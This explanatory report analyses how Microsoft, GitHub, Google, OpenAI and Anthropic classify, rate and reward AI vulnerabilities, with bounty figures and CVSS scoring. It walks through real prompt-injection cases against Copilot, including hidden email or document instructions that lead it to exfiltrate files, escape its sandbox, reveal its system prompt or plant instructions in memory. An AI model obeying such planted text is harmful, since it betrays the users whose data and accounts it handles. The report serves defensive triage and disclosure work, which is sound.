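In its 2023 announcement, Microsoft explained that the ability to insert text into a prompt is not always a vulnerability. Inserting irrelevant text doesn't count as one, but inserting an instruction that makes the model perform a completely different task does. This distinction is necessary because an email assistant has to read strangers' messages to be useful. If inserting any text counted, every such assistant would have a vulnerability that its developers could not remove.

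Under Microsoft's rules for perturbation, a researcher has to show a clear change to valid inputs that consistently leads to wrong outputs and has a demonstrable security impact. A photograph that a classifier happens to mislabel fails this test. A pattern that makes the classifier mislabel almost any photograph meets the first two conditions, but the researcher still has to show a security impact. Microsoft gave no figure for "consistently", so it is unclear whether an attack that works one time in ten would qualify.

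The table also doesn't define user interaction. Suppose a user asks the assistant about the budget, and the application retrieves a stranger's email that makes the assistant send out the profit forecast. The user typed a question but never opened the email. Microsoft's examples of interaction are clicks, which suggests that this attack is Critical. If typing the question counted as interaction, the attack would be rated Important, and prompt injection could be Critical only in assistants that process mail without being asked. The Windows bug bar treats opening a file as normal use, and treating a question to an assistant the same way would be sensible.

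### Extraction attacks and data classification

The severity of an attack that extracts information through a model's answers depends on how sensitive the information is. Microsoft takes its four sensitivity labels from the severity table for online services it published in April 2023. The examples below are also Microsoft's.

| Label | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | Disclosure would do significant harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers | Payment data, customer data, software tokens |
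| Confidential | Disclosure would do them moderate harm | Confidential source code, business account data |
| General | Business data not meant for the public | Postcodes not linked to a person, real-time location data |
| Public | Data meant for the public | Open source code, announced financial reports |

Microsoft lists postcodes as General only if they are not linked to an individual, but surprisingly, it lists real-time location data as General without that condition. Someone's live location could help a stalker, so it deserves a higher label when it identifies a person. Microsoft does allow exceptions case by case.

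The next table gives the severity of each attack. The label applies to the model's architecture or weights for model extraction, and to the training data or users' inputs for the other attacks.

| Attack | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | Important | Moderate | Low |
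| Training-data reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Input extraction | Important | Low | Low |
| Model extraction | Critical | Important | Low |

These ratings apply only if the attacker can become sufficiently certain of the result. In Microsoft's example of reconstruction, the attacker also could not have produced the copy without access to the model. Getting a model to complete a standard legal notice would therefore not qualify.

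Microsoft doesn't explain why some attacks rank above others when the data has the same label. One possible reason for ranking attribute inference above membership inference is that it gives the attacker a new fact, while membership inference confirms that a record the attacker already has was in the training set. But that reason doesn't hold when membership is itself the secret. If a model was trained only on letters written by a psychiatric clinic's patients, anyone who confirms that a letter was in the training set learns that its writer was a patient. Microsoft would rate that finding Moderate, but would rate inferring a diagnosis from a record in a general hospital's training set Important, although the harm to the patient could be much the same.

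Model extraction is the only attack in the table that can be Critical. Suppose a company trains a model on its customers' letters and labels both the letters and the weights Highly Confidential. A flaw that lets an outsider copy the weights is Critical, but one that lets an outsider reconstruct the letters is only Important. The higher rating may be justified because a copied model lets the attacker carry out other attacks offline, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they reconstructed 40 faces from a copied face recognition model. However, the rating doesn't depend on whether the weights reveal anything about the training data.

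The table also sets no minimum for how much of a model the attacker must recover. Copying the two-feature spam filter, which takes three queries, would be rated Critical if the mail service labelled its weights Confidential, and Low if it had published them. The rating for recovering only the last layer of a large language model is less clear.

Extracting a system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, is not a vulnerability under these rules, however sensitive the prompt. In 2023, Microsoft had listed the system prompt among the data whose label would determine the severity. The table gives no reason for excluding it. An operator who puts a database password in the prompt therefore can't expect Microsoft to rate its disclosure under this rule. If someone used the password to read customers' records, Microsoft could still rate that under its rules for ordinary flaws.

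### What the ordinary categories still cover

Microsoft's ordinary categories still cover directly stealing a weight file (information disclosure), changing the stored weights after training (tampering) and making a model respond slowly (denial of service). Microsoft wrote in 2023 that existing categories already covered many of the flaws that could arise in AI systems.

The online services table covers the web application around the model. If the application displays a model's answer without removing program code from it, an attacker can get the model to include a script that the victim's browser may run. This flaw is called cross-site scripting, and Microsoft rates it Critical if, without any action by the victim, the script can steal the data that keeps a user logged in. A reviewer needs both tables because an attack can begin with the model and do its damage through an ordinary flaw in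 the application.

The two tables can rank the same loss differently. Suppose an attacker obtains another customer's private email, which is Highly Confidential because it is customer data. The flaw is Critical if a missing permission check exposed the email, or if a hidden instruction made the assistant send it out without a click. It is only Important if the model recited the email from its training data, or repeated it after the other customer had typed it in.

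The rules already exclude attacks that leave the attacker too uncertain of the result, so the fact that attackers are often less sure of the result of an extraction attack may not justify its lower rank. Another possible justification is that extraction is harder to carry out, since both tables allow Microsoft to consider ease of exploitation. Neither table states how much difference that should make, so a flaw's final rank may differ from the one in its row. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, published in May 2026, Microsoft wrote that severity still depended on real-world impact and exploitability, and that it was not changing its bug bar at that time.

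### How the rules changed after 2023

In August 2023, Microsoft called its new category "command injection", partly to include commands that were not text, such as a specially made image. By November 2024, the table used the more common term "prompt injection". The 2023 definition required only a departure from the model's intended behaviour, but the newer one required unintended output with "a specific security impact".

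The test of harm to others also became narrower. In 2023, an attack was out of scope if only the attacker saw the result, and severity was higher if other users saw the result or if it affected decisions about them. Under the later table, only stolen data and privileged actions count.

This change affects David C's example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The recruiter's model approves the applicant, and someone better qualified may miss out on an interview. The 2023 rules would have treated this as a vulnerability because the manipulated answer affects a decision about other people. Under the later rules, it counts as a content-related issue unless the approval also triggers a privileged action, such as giving the applicant an account on the company's systems.

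The narrower test matters even more for classifiers. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that perturbation mainly applies to systems that make decisions, but most classifiers can't send out a user's data or act on a user's behalf. A spammer who finds a reliable way past a spam filter changes what thousands of people receive, even though the filter only puts messages in the wrong folder. This flaw is also a content-related issue if the rules are read literally.

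Microsoft changed its rules for poisoning twice. In 2023, it distinguished data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's architecture, training code or settings. To count as either, an attack had to have a demonstrable effect on the final model. A backdoor counted if it persisted into that model and specific inputs could trigger it. Poisoning that affected only the attacker was out of scope.

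The 2024 table combined the two types in one row. It rated poisoning Critical if the model made decisions that affected other users or produced content shown directly to them, and Low if the poisoning affected only the attacker. Microsoft later dropped the whole category, called "model manipulation", from the classification. The *Copilot Bounty Program* page, which lists Microsoft's rewards for reporting flaws in its Copilot assistant, has an entry dated September 16, 2025 saying that the company removed the category from its awards to match the severity classification. The page doesn't explain why the classification changed.

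Microsoft also added categories for harmful or wrong content, and the document is now called the Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems. These categories have no severity ratings, but researchers can still report content problems through Microsoft's security portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the impact. In July 2024, Paverd had said the bug bar covered only security issues for the time being, and there was a plan to think more broadly.

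A team that handles both security and content safety reports can't use the table to compare them. It can rank a leaked email against a copied model, but not against an answer that gives a user dangerous medical advice. This affects many cases, because *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that most observed AI incidents involved content safety, although vendors and researchers concentrated on technical flaws.

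### What Microsoft pays for each kind of flaw

Microsoft launched its AI bounty programme in October 2023 for the chatbot in its search engine Bing, with a top award of $15,000. According to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*, this amount was available for a Critical flaw in any of the three AI categories: inference manipulation, model manipulation and extraction. Microsoft increased its awards in November 2024, raising the maximum to $30,000 for all three.

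For a Critical flaw, Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run the attacker's own code, but only up to $8,000 for inference manipulation or extraction attacks. The maximum award for inference manipulation has fallen by almost three-quarters since late 2024. The revision history lists new types of flaw in January 2025 and an updated award table in May 2025, but no reason for the reduction.

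These awards are a poor guide to severity. An Important code injection earns up to $20,000, while a Critical inference manipulation earns at most $8,000. Critical cross-site scripting, which is not an AI flaw, has the same $8,000 limit.

The category of a report can matter more to a researcher than its severity. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest one. Suppose a hidden instruction makes Copilot run an attacker's program on Microsoft's servers. The attack starts as prompt injection, but if Microsoft accepts that it results in code injection, the maximum award rises by $22,000. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to check whether an unusual prompt also has a conventional consequence, such as code injection.

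Microsoft's Copilot bounty programme began paying for Moderate flaws in February 2025. It offered up to $5,000 because, according to Microsoft, even moderate flaws can have significant effects (*Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, 2025). The maximum for a Moderate extraction flaw is now $1,000, so a researcher could normally expect no more than that for demonstrating membership inference. Microsoft paid nothing for Moderate flaws during an early 2026 hacking event for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Outlook and Word.

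Until October 2026, the award also depended on the quality of the report. A low-quality report of a Critical inference manipulation flaw earned $2,000. According to Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, the full $8,000 required a reliable demonstration and a correct analysis of the flaw, including its root cause as far as possible. These standards suit a missing check in a program better than a model's response to a prompt, which may vary between runs and have no single identifiable cause. Since October 20, 2026, Microsoft has rated new reports Complete or Not Complete. The maximum awards for a Complete report of a Critical flaw are still $30,000 for code injection and $8,000 for inference manipulation.

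### Five findings under three sets of rules

The following example applies the 2019, 2024 and current rules to two products. The first is the email assistant, whose supplier trained its model partly on customers' letters. The second is an image classifier that reads road signs for several car makers. Its owner labels the weights Confidential and offers the classifier through a query interface.

| Finding | 2019 | 2024 | Current | Deciding fact under the current rules |
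|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send out private files without a click | No entry | Critical | Critical | Another user's data leaves, and the user does nothing |
| An outsider confirms that a customer's letter was in the assistant's training data | None; a privacy issue | Moderate | Moderate | Customer data is Highly Confidential |
| A sticker makes the classifier misread a stop sign | Critical | Content-related issue | Content-related issue | No data leaves, and nobody gains a privileged action |
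| Poisoned photographs plant a backdoor in the classifier | Critical | Critical | No row | Microsoft dropped the category |
| A customer copies the classifier's weights through queries | Moderate | Critical | Critical | The weights are Confidential |

Small changes to the facts would change several of these ratings. If the user had to click a link before the assistant sent the files, the first finding would be rated Important. If the stranger's email only made the assistant write a misleading summary, the finding would be a content-related issue.

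The second finding counts only if the outsider becomes certain enough. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues left such findings to the privacy team because the attack did not disclose the record itself. Microsoft's security team now rates them as Moderate at most.

The severity of copying the weights depends on a label chosen by their owner. Copying them would be rated Important if the owner labelled them General, and Low if the owner published them. The 2019 rating depended instead on the model's purpose. Copying a sign reader would probably have been rated Moderate, but copying a malware detector would have been Important because the attacker could use the copy to develop malware that the original would miss.

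Copying the classifier's weights now ranks above using a sticker to make it misread a stop sign, because the rating for copying rose and the rating for the sticker fell.

### Physical harm and poisoning

The sticker could kill someone, but under the current rules it falls in the same class as a chatbot's offensive answer. Microsoft's general definition of a vulnerability includes a loss of integrity, which arguably occurs when a stranger controls how a car reads a sign, but the AI table lists only stolen data and privileged actions as security consequences of a manipulated output. Driving past the sign is hard to class as a privileged action on the driver's behalf, because a car doesn't need special rights to keep moving.

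Microsoft described the table's categories as covering every kind of AI, and its older guidance depends on them for severities. That guidance, the AI/ML bug bar by Marshall and colleagues, still includes the altered stop sign, but the table gives the attack no severity. The omission is easier to defend when Microsoft is triaging reports about its own products, since Copilot doesn't control cars. Microsoft also reserves the right to classify flaws that the table omits.

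A company that uses Microsoft's table to rate flaws in vehicles or medical devices should therefore add injury as a third consequence. It would also need to consider what the whole product does with a wrong answer from the model.

Existing categories cover some kinds of poisoning. If an intruder breaks into a data store and changes the training photographs, Microsoft can treat the break-in as improper access control or tampering. But the billing company's competitor, who skewed the spam filter by sending real junk mail about invoices, did not bypass any access control. The attack also does not fit inference manipulation, because that category excludes attacks that modify the model.

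Microsoft could still rate such an attack at its discretion. But outside researchers couldn't predict the result from the table, and two engineers might reach different answers, which is the problem bug bars were supposed to solve. Data poisoning is the first threat in the AI/ML bug bar and now has no severity in either document, though the missing row doesn't show that Microsoft considers it harmless.

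## Which reports count: disputed cases and company policies

Microsoft's table leaves room for judgement on questions such as what counts as user interaction and when a manipulated answer has a security impact. Microsoft has used that judgement on reports about Copilot, fixing several flaws that let strangers steal users' data and closing reports in which a researcher got past one of Copilot's restrictions without reaching anyone else's data.

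### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

In January 2025, the startup Aim Security found that it could reach a company's internal data through Microsoft Copilot by sending one employee an email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack, which Aim named EchoLeak. The email contained hidden instructions, which Copilot followed after scanning the employee's mail in the background. It pulled sensitive data from internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. An attacker could have obtained emails, spreadsheets and chats without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft's table rates such a flaw Critical, and Goldman also calls it critical.

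Microsoft said it had fixed EchoLeak before the flaw affected any customers. The work took five months. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman the problem was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered related problems in May.

Gruss expected more attacks of this kind because agents still process trusted and untrusted text together. In the summer of 2026 the same research group, by then called Cato AI Labs, reported three more ways to steal data through Copilot. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft received the reports between July 29 and August 20 and fixed the flaws between September 17 and November 15, so each fix took less than four months.

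The ReLeak attacks are relevant to what counts as user interaction. The victim asks Copilot to manage the inbox, and Copilot comes across the hostile email while doing so, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). TechRadar still calls the attacks zero-click, which fits the view that typing a request is normal use.

SearchLeak did need a click. The data security company Varonis found that a link to a genuine Microsoft page could make Copilot search the mail, calendar and files of whoever clicked it and pass the results to an attacker. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists login codes, meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans among the things an attacker could have obtained. The attack combined a flaw that let the link carry an instruction to Copilot with two conventional web flaws that let the results reach the attacker. Varonis thought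 each of the three might seem manageable on its own.

Microsoft published the flaw on June 4, 2026, as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it Critical but also lists user interaction as a requirement for the attack. Under the AI table, a prompt injection that needs a click is only Important, so a researcher who relied on that table would have predicted the wrong rank. Microsoft gives no reason for the higher rank. It may have applied its table for online services, where exposing customer data can be Critical, or it may have made an exception.

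The presence or absence of a CVE identifier can also mislead. In January 2026, Microsoft fixed Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack that Varonis had found in the consumer version of Copilot. The attack exposed a user's location, chat history and record of opened files. Reprompt had no CVE identifier when iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reported the fix, so anyone counting Copilot's vulnerabilities from the CVE list would have missed it.

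### Four findings that Microsoft closed

Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) describes a dispute that the security news site BleepingComputer had covered on January 6, 2026. The security engineer John Russell had reported four weaknesses in Copilot, and Microsoft closed the reports because they did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability. TecnetOne, a technology company that discussed the case on its blog, lists them under three headings, which make four if typed and hidden instructions count separately:

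- Instructions typed by the user, or hidden in a document, made Copilot reveal its system prompt.
- A user could upload a forbidden type of file by first converting it to plain text.
- A user could run commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code.

Microsoft told BleepingComputer that a report can be out of scope if the finding crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment, or reveals only information that users with low privileges can see. Microsoft did not publicly say which reasons applied to which findings.

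#### Russell's case

Russell pointed out that Anthropic's Claude refused the inputs that Copilot accepted. He concluded that Copilot failed to check input properly and that Microsoft could not excuse this as a limitation of language models. The comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have blocked those inputs. It is weaker evidence that Claude would refuse the same requests in different words, and it doesn't show whether the findings harmed anyone, since a flaw that is easy to fix can still be harmless.

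The more persuasive argument is that attackers can build on a broken restriction. SearchLeak needed all three of its flaws. A researcher who had reported only the first would have shown that a link could put words into Copilot's search box, which sounds trivial. Varonis had already used that technique in Reprompt and was surprised that it also worked in Copilot's business version.

Knowledge of a system's defences can also help an attacker. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, an attack that Varonis developed by repeatedly asking Copilot questions about itself. The attack could reach the text of emails, stored files and calendar entries, and could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory of a user, where they would remain even if the user changed their password. An attacker might similarly learn from a system prompt which defences to avoid.

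#### Microsoft's case

Almost any behaviour could be a step in some attack, so if Microsoft rated each one by the worst attack that might include it, nearly every report would be Critical. Microsoft (2025) explained that the risk of indirect prompt injection exists whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input, but only some manipulations lead to a specific security impact. Requiring a demonstrated impact separates those manipulations from the rest.

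The requirement also fits the findings. Copilot's sandbox is an isolated environment meant to let code run without endangering anything else. A user who runs a command there gains nothing unless the command can escape the sandbox. TecnetOne notes that OWASP does not consider exposure of the system prompt a vulnerability in itself. The danger comes from putting secrets in the prompt or relying on it to enforce permissions.

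The upload restriction is Russell's best example, because he broke an explicit rule. Under the CVE Program's wording, a behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy can be a vulnerability, so whether this bypass counts depends on why Microsoft forbids those files. Converting a file to get it through defeats a defence if Microsoft considers such files dangerous, but violates no security policy if Copilot's software simply can't read them. According to Mynavi News, one other researcher agreed that it was a vulnerability, while others saw ordinary poor input checking and objected to treating each instance as a separate discovery.

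#### Facts that would change the verdict

Russell's report about commands in the sandbox did not show a way to escape it. In February 2026, the data security company Rubrik told Microsoft of a later attack that escaped the same kind of sandbox. Knight (2026) reports in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* that the attack needed only a single Word document. When a victim gave the document to Copilot, its hidden instructions broke out of the sandbox through a flaw in the software that runs containers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The attacker could then ask the victim's Copilot questions, such as which documents contained a password, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the Word document.

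Microsoft fixed this flaw in April, gave it the identifier CVE-2026-32193 and paid Rubrik $48,000, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. The payment exceeds the Copilot programme's $30,000 maximum, which suggests that it came from another programme, perhaps because the faulty component belonged to Azure.

Rubrik's attack crossed the sandbox boundary and reached another person's data, while Russell's commands, as reported, did neither. The table applies the same reasoning to all four findings, using Microsoft's published rules.

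| Finding | Why it has no severity as reported | What would give it one |
|---|---|---|
| A typed instruction reveals the system prompt | Microsoft's AI table excludes system prompts | The prompt contains a password that opens other people's data |
| A hidden instruction reveals the system prompt | The same exclusion applies | The instruction makes Copilot send out the reader's files or act in the reader's name |
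| A converted file gets past the upload filter | The file stays in the uploader's own session | The file reaches another user or compromises the service that processes it |
| Commands run in the sandbox | Copilot is supposed to run code there | The commands reach the host machine, an internal network or another customer |

The last row depends on whether the sandbox is isolated. Copilot's sandbox had no internet connection when Rubrik attacked it, but the machine it ran on did. In one of the ReLeak attacks, code in the sandbox sent data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Nothing suggests that either group used Russell's findings. Still, a company that closes a report because a boundary is supposed to contain the flaw should check that the boundary holds, since the researcher may have stopped before testing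 it.

### What the policies of 264 AI companies cover

Most AI companies give researchers much less guidance than Microsoft does. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from nine product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, then sorted the passages about AI by topic. Two researchers separately classified 100 of the 422 passages and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

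For 96 companies (36%), they found no way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address. Another 40% paid bounties, and the rest accepted reports without paying. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

The study's best-known percentages have denominators much smaller than 264 because they compare how often policies include and exclude a type of report, leaving out policies that don't mention it.

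| Type of report | Included | Excluded | Share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

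The study's introduction lists the share for hallucination as 17%, which is the one inclusion divided by the six exclusions. The correct share is one in seven, or 14%, which appears later in the study. With numbers this small, one company can change the result noticeably. If one of the nine policies that include model extraction dropped it, the share would fall from 90% to 80%. The ten policies that include prompt injection are less than 4% of all the companies studied.

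A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention them, but Cursor had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies with no mention of AI in their policies. Researchers have to find a flaw and write the report before they learn whether one of these companies will count it.

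The large differences in the table are still informative. Companies usually accept a report that describes a loss they already recognise, such as a stranger reading customers' data or copying a valuable model. They more often reject one that describes only a technique or an unwelcome answer from the model. Companies may be more willing to accept reports of model extraction partly because they are the victims. Google's policy, for example, described a model's architecture and weights as sensitive intellectual property.

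Eight companies excluded some AI reports for lack of demonstrated impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted the risk as low, and two wrote that they couldn't patch the problem. These reasons don't all concern severity. A company that excludes a flaw because nobody can patch it has made a decision about its own workload, and the flaw may still do great harm.

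#### What companies pay

Only 33 bounty programmes both accepted AI vulnerabilities and published their rewards. Twenty of these paid the same rates for AI flaws as for conventional ones. Four paid less for AI flaws, and nine paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because they classed their AI products as core assets. No company's top award for an AI flaw exceeded its top award for a conventional one.

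Piao and colleagues suggest that the four lower-paying companies may consider AI flaws less harmful or easier to find. A company can reasonably pay less for a flaw that is easy to find, since a bounty has to compensate the researcher for time and skill. But ease of discovery is a poor reason to lower the flaw's severity rating, because an attacker will find it easily too.

### The rules at GitHub, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

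The study covers policies up to August 2025, and some large companies have changed theirs since. GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, has some of the most detailed rules. They cover its coding assistant, which is also called Copilot.

| Company | Pays for | Handles through a separate channel | Excludes from bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Prompt injection that exposes another customer's or repository's data, exceeds permissions, or acts without a required confirmation | Unsafe code suggestions | Influence over Copilot's output alone; changes that the user approved |
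| Google | Attacks that alter a victim's account or data, or steal sensitive data | False or harmful answers | Jailbreaks and false answers in the user's own session, under its earlier rules |
| OpenAI | Conventional flaws, and under a second programme, AI abuse and safety risks | Jailbreaks on certain dangerous subjects, in private campaigns | General jailbreaks without demonstrable safety or abuse impact |

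#### GitHub

GitHub does not reward reports that only show untrusted text changing what Copilot writes. A hidden comment that steers GitHub's coding agent within its assigned repository (a project's store of code) is also ineligible. An eligible report shows the agent reaching a secret or a repository outside its assignment, or getting its changes into a protected branch without the required review. Researchers can report patterns of unsafe code suggestions to a separate email address, but the bounty programme does not cover those reports.

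GitHub also excludes any change that the user approved, on the principle that "Copilot proposes; you decide." If a stranger's hidden text leads Copilot to suggest a harmful script and the user runs it, GitHub treats the result as the user's decision. The Windows bug bar is less strict: a warning lowers the rank of code execution but doesn't remove it. GitHub's rule is clear and easy to apply, but it relies on human approval, the control that Microsoft's own testers defeated most consistently. A fairer test would be whether the approval request showed plainly what was about to happen.

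#### Google

Google introduced a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of the programme's examples, a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports a top award of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's flagship products, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data from them. The $30,000 in OODA Loop's title presumably includes bonuses. A single panel checks each report against both the security and abuse tables and pays the higher amount, so filing a report under the wrong heading doesn't reduce the award.

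Google pays more for an injection that changes something than for one that leaks something, while Microsoft treats stolen data and privileged actions alike. A company might want Google's distinction because some changes can cause harm before anyone has time to respond, as when an injection opens the door and a stranger walks in.

Before October 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered two situations that Microsoft's table leaves out. The first was prompt injection into a tool whose answers help make decisions that directly affect other users, so a job applicant's hidden instruction to a screening model might have qualified. The second was the extraction of a hidden prompt that contained sensitive information. Whether Russell's first finding qualified under this rule would have depended on what Copilot's prompt contained.

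#### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the 2025 study, OpenAI was one of eight companies that took reports about AI through an unpaid channel outside their main programmes. It argued that problems with a model are unsuited to bounties because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It has since opened the Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff from the safety and main programmes assess the reports, and OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other.

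OpenAI lists prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or steal data under safety, while Microsoft lists them under security. The label makes no difference to the victim, but it can affect the researcher, because safety and security programmes may require different evidence and offer different awards.

General jailbreaks remain out of scope if they only produce content such as rude language. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have specific remedies. OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular dangers. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer all ten questions in a set on biological and chemical safety.

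Anthropic has gone further in paying for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues count it among nine companies that actively support AI reports. Its policy invites reports on any safety concern about Claude, and it expanded its bounty programme to cover weaknesses in its safeguards. The researchers connect this with the view that safeguards improve with time and attention. On that view, a jailbreak is worth paying for even if nobody can fix it completely, because each one helps engineers strengthen the next version.

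### Whether a security bar should rate harmful content

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot usually receives text they asked for. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because each one "impacts a user's own session". A bug bar rates harm that an attacker does to someone else through the system, so it doesn't apply when only the attacker sees the answer. Piao and colleagues compare this with a spelling checker, which nobody expects to stop working on an abusive letter.

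The usual remedy, a repair scheduled by severity, doesn't suit content problems either. Engineers can close a leak by restricting where an assistant may send mail, but no single change will stop a model from producing dangerous advice altogether. Under a deadline, they might block only the wording in the report, and equivalent wordings would still work. Excluding these reports also protects triage staff from too many submissions, since anyone can get a chatbot to say something offensive.

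The argument that an answer affects only the user's own session fails when the answer helps the user hurt other people. Instructions for making a pathogen can harm people who never used the product. A company can also test for a content problem quite precisely. OpenAI's challenge, for example, used ten fixed questions and required a single prompt to defeat the safeguard on all of them. A report that meets such a standard is easier to verify than many reports of prompt injection.

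Piao and colleagues found that 41% of about 320 known incidents involving companies in their sample concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on press coverage, so embarrassing answers are probably overrepresented relative to unpublicised thefts. The comparison also does not show that security teams should handle these problems. Many false or biased answers involve no attacker, so a team trained to keep intruders out may have little to contribute.

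Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track safety problems through dedicated channels and share data with outside researchers, but they don't argue that the security programme should accept these problems. This is reasonable, but reports sent to a separate channel can easily go unranked and unpaid. A company could prevent that by writing a second table that ranks content problems by the severity of the possible harm, the number of people it could reach and how reliably the safeguard fails. OpenAI's practice of moving reports between two teams would help with cases that fit both tables. If the same engineers had to fix a serious content problem and a Critical data leak, managers would still have to decide which to fix first.

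## Scoring ML vulnerabilities with CVSS and its alternatives

Buyers cannot compare flaws in software from different suppliers if each supplier rates severity on its own scale. The usual shared scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

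### How CVSS arrives at a number

Version 3.1, which many CVE records still use, gives each answer a fixed weight.

| Metric | Possible answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for the last two if scope changes) |
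| User interaction | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged or changed; this selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability impact | For each: none 0; low 0.22; high 0.56 |

Scope changes when the damage reaches beyond the flawed component, into something under separate control. The first four weights give the exploitability, and the last three (C, I and A) give the loss:

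exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If scope is unchanged:

impact = 6.42 × loss

score = impact + exploitability

If scope changes:

impact = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The assessor caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

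A team writing a bug bar can give any row any rank, so it can make an exception for one kind of flaw without changing how the others are ranked. CVSS applies the same arithmetic to all 2,592 combinations of metric values. It also produces a number for every flaw, including kinds nobody had thought of when FIRST wrote the formula.

The method works well for CVE-2026-24307, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain information over a network. Microsoft rated the attack as easy, requiring no account but some action by a user. It also judged that the attack changed scope and did high damage to confidentiality and integrity but none to availability. These ratings give an exploitability of 2.835, a loss of 0.8064 and an impact of 5.758. The score is 1.08 × (2.835 + 5.758) = 9.28, which rounds up to 9.3, or Critical.

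The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored the same flaw 7.5 (High). Its analysts disagreed with Microsoft on three answers. Changing Microsoft's answers one at a time shows how much each disagreement affects the score.

| Answer changed to the NVD's | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Microsoft's version) | 9.3 |
| No user interaction needed | 10.0 |
| Scope unchanged | 8.1 |
| No damage to integrity | 7.4 |
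| All three | 7.5 |

Most of the gap between the two scores comes from the integrity metric. The public description mentions only disclosure, which supports the NVD's score. But the person credited with finding the flaw works at Microsoft, so the company probably knows details it left out. An outsider can't tell which score is right, but can see exactly what the two organisations disagree about. The flaw suits CVSS in other ways too, since it affects one named product, has a conventional consequence, and had a fix.

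### A notice about every classifier

In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, warned in notice VU#425163 that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give whatever wrong answer they choose. Spring and colleagues, who worked at the centre's parent institute, tried to score this vulnerability.

Spring and colleagues followed the CVSS instruction to assume a "reasonable worst case" when scoring an attack on a classifier. They assumed that in some deployments an attacker can send inputs over a network and automate the attack, without an account or help from a user. Controlling the classifier may also change the behaviour of the car or robot that contains it, so they scored scope as changed. They rated the wrong answer as a high loss of integrity and the resulting crash as a high loss of availability,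 and set confidentiality to none.

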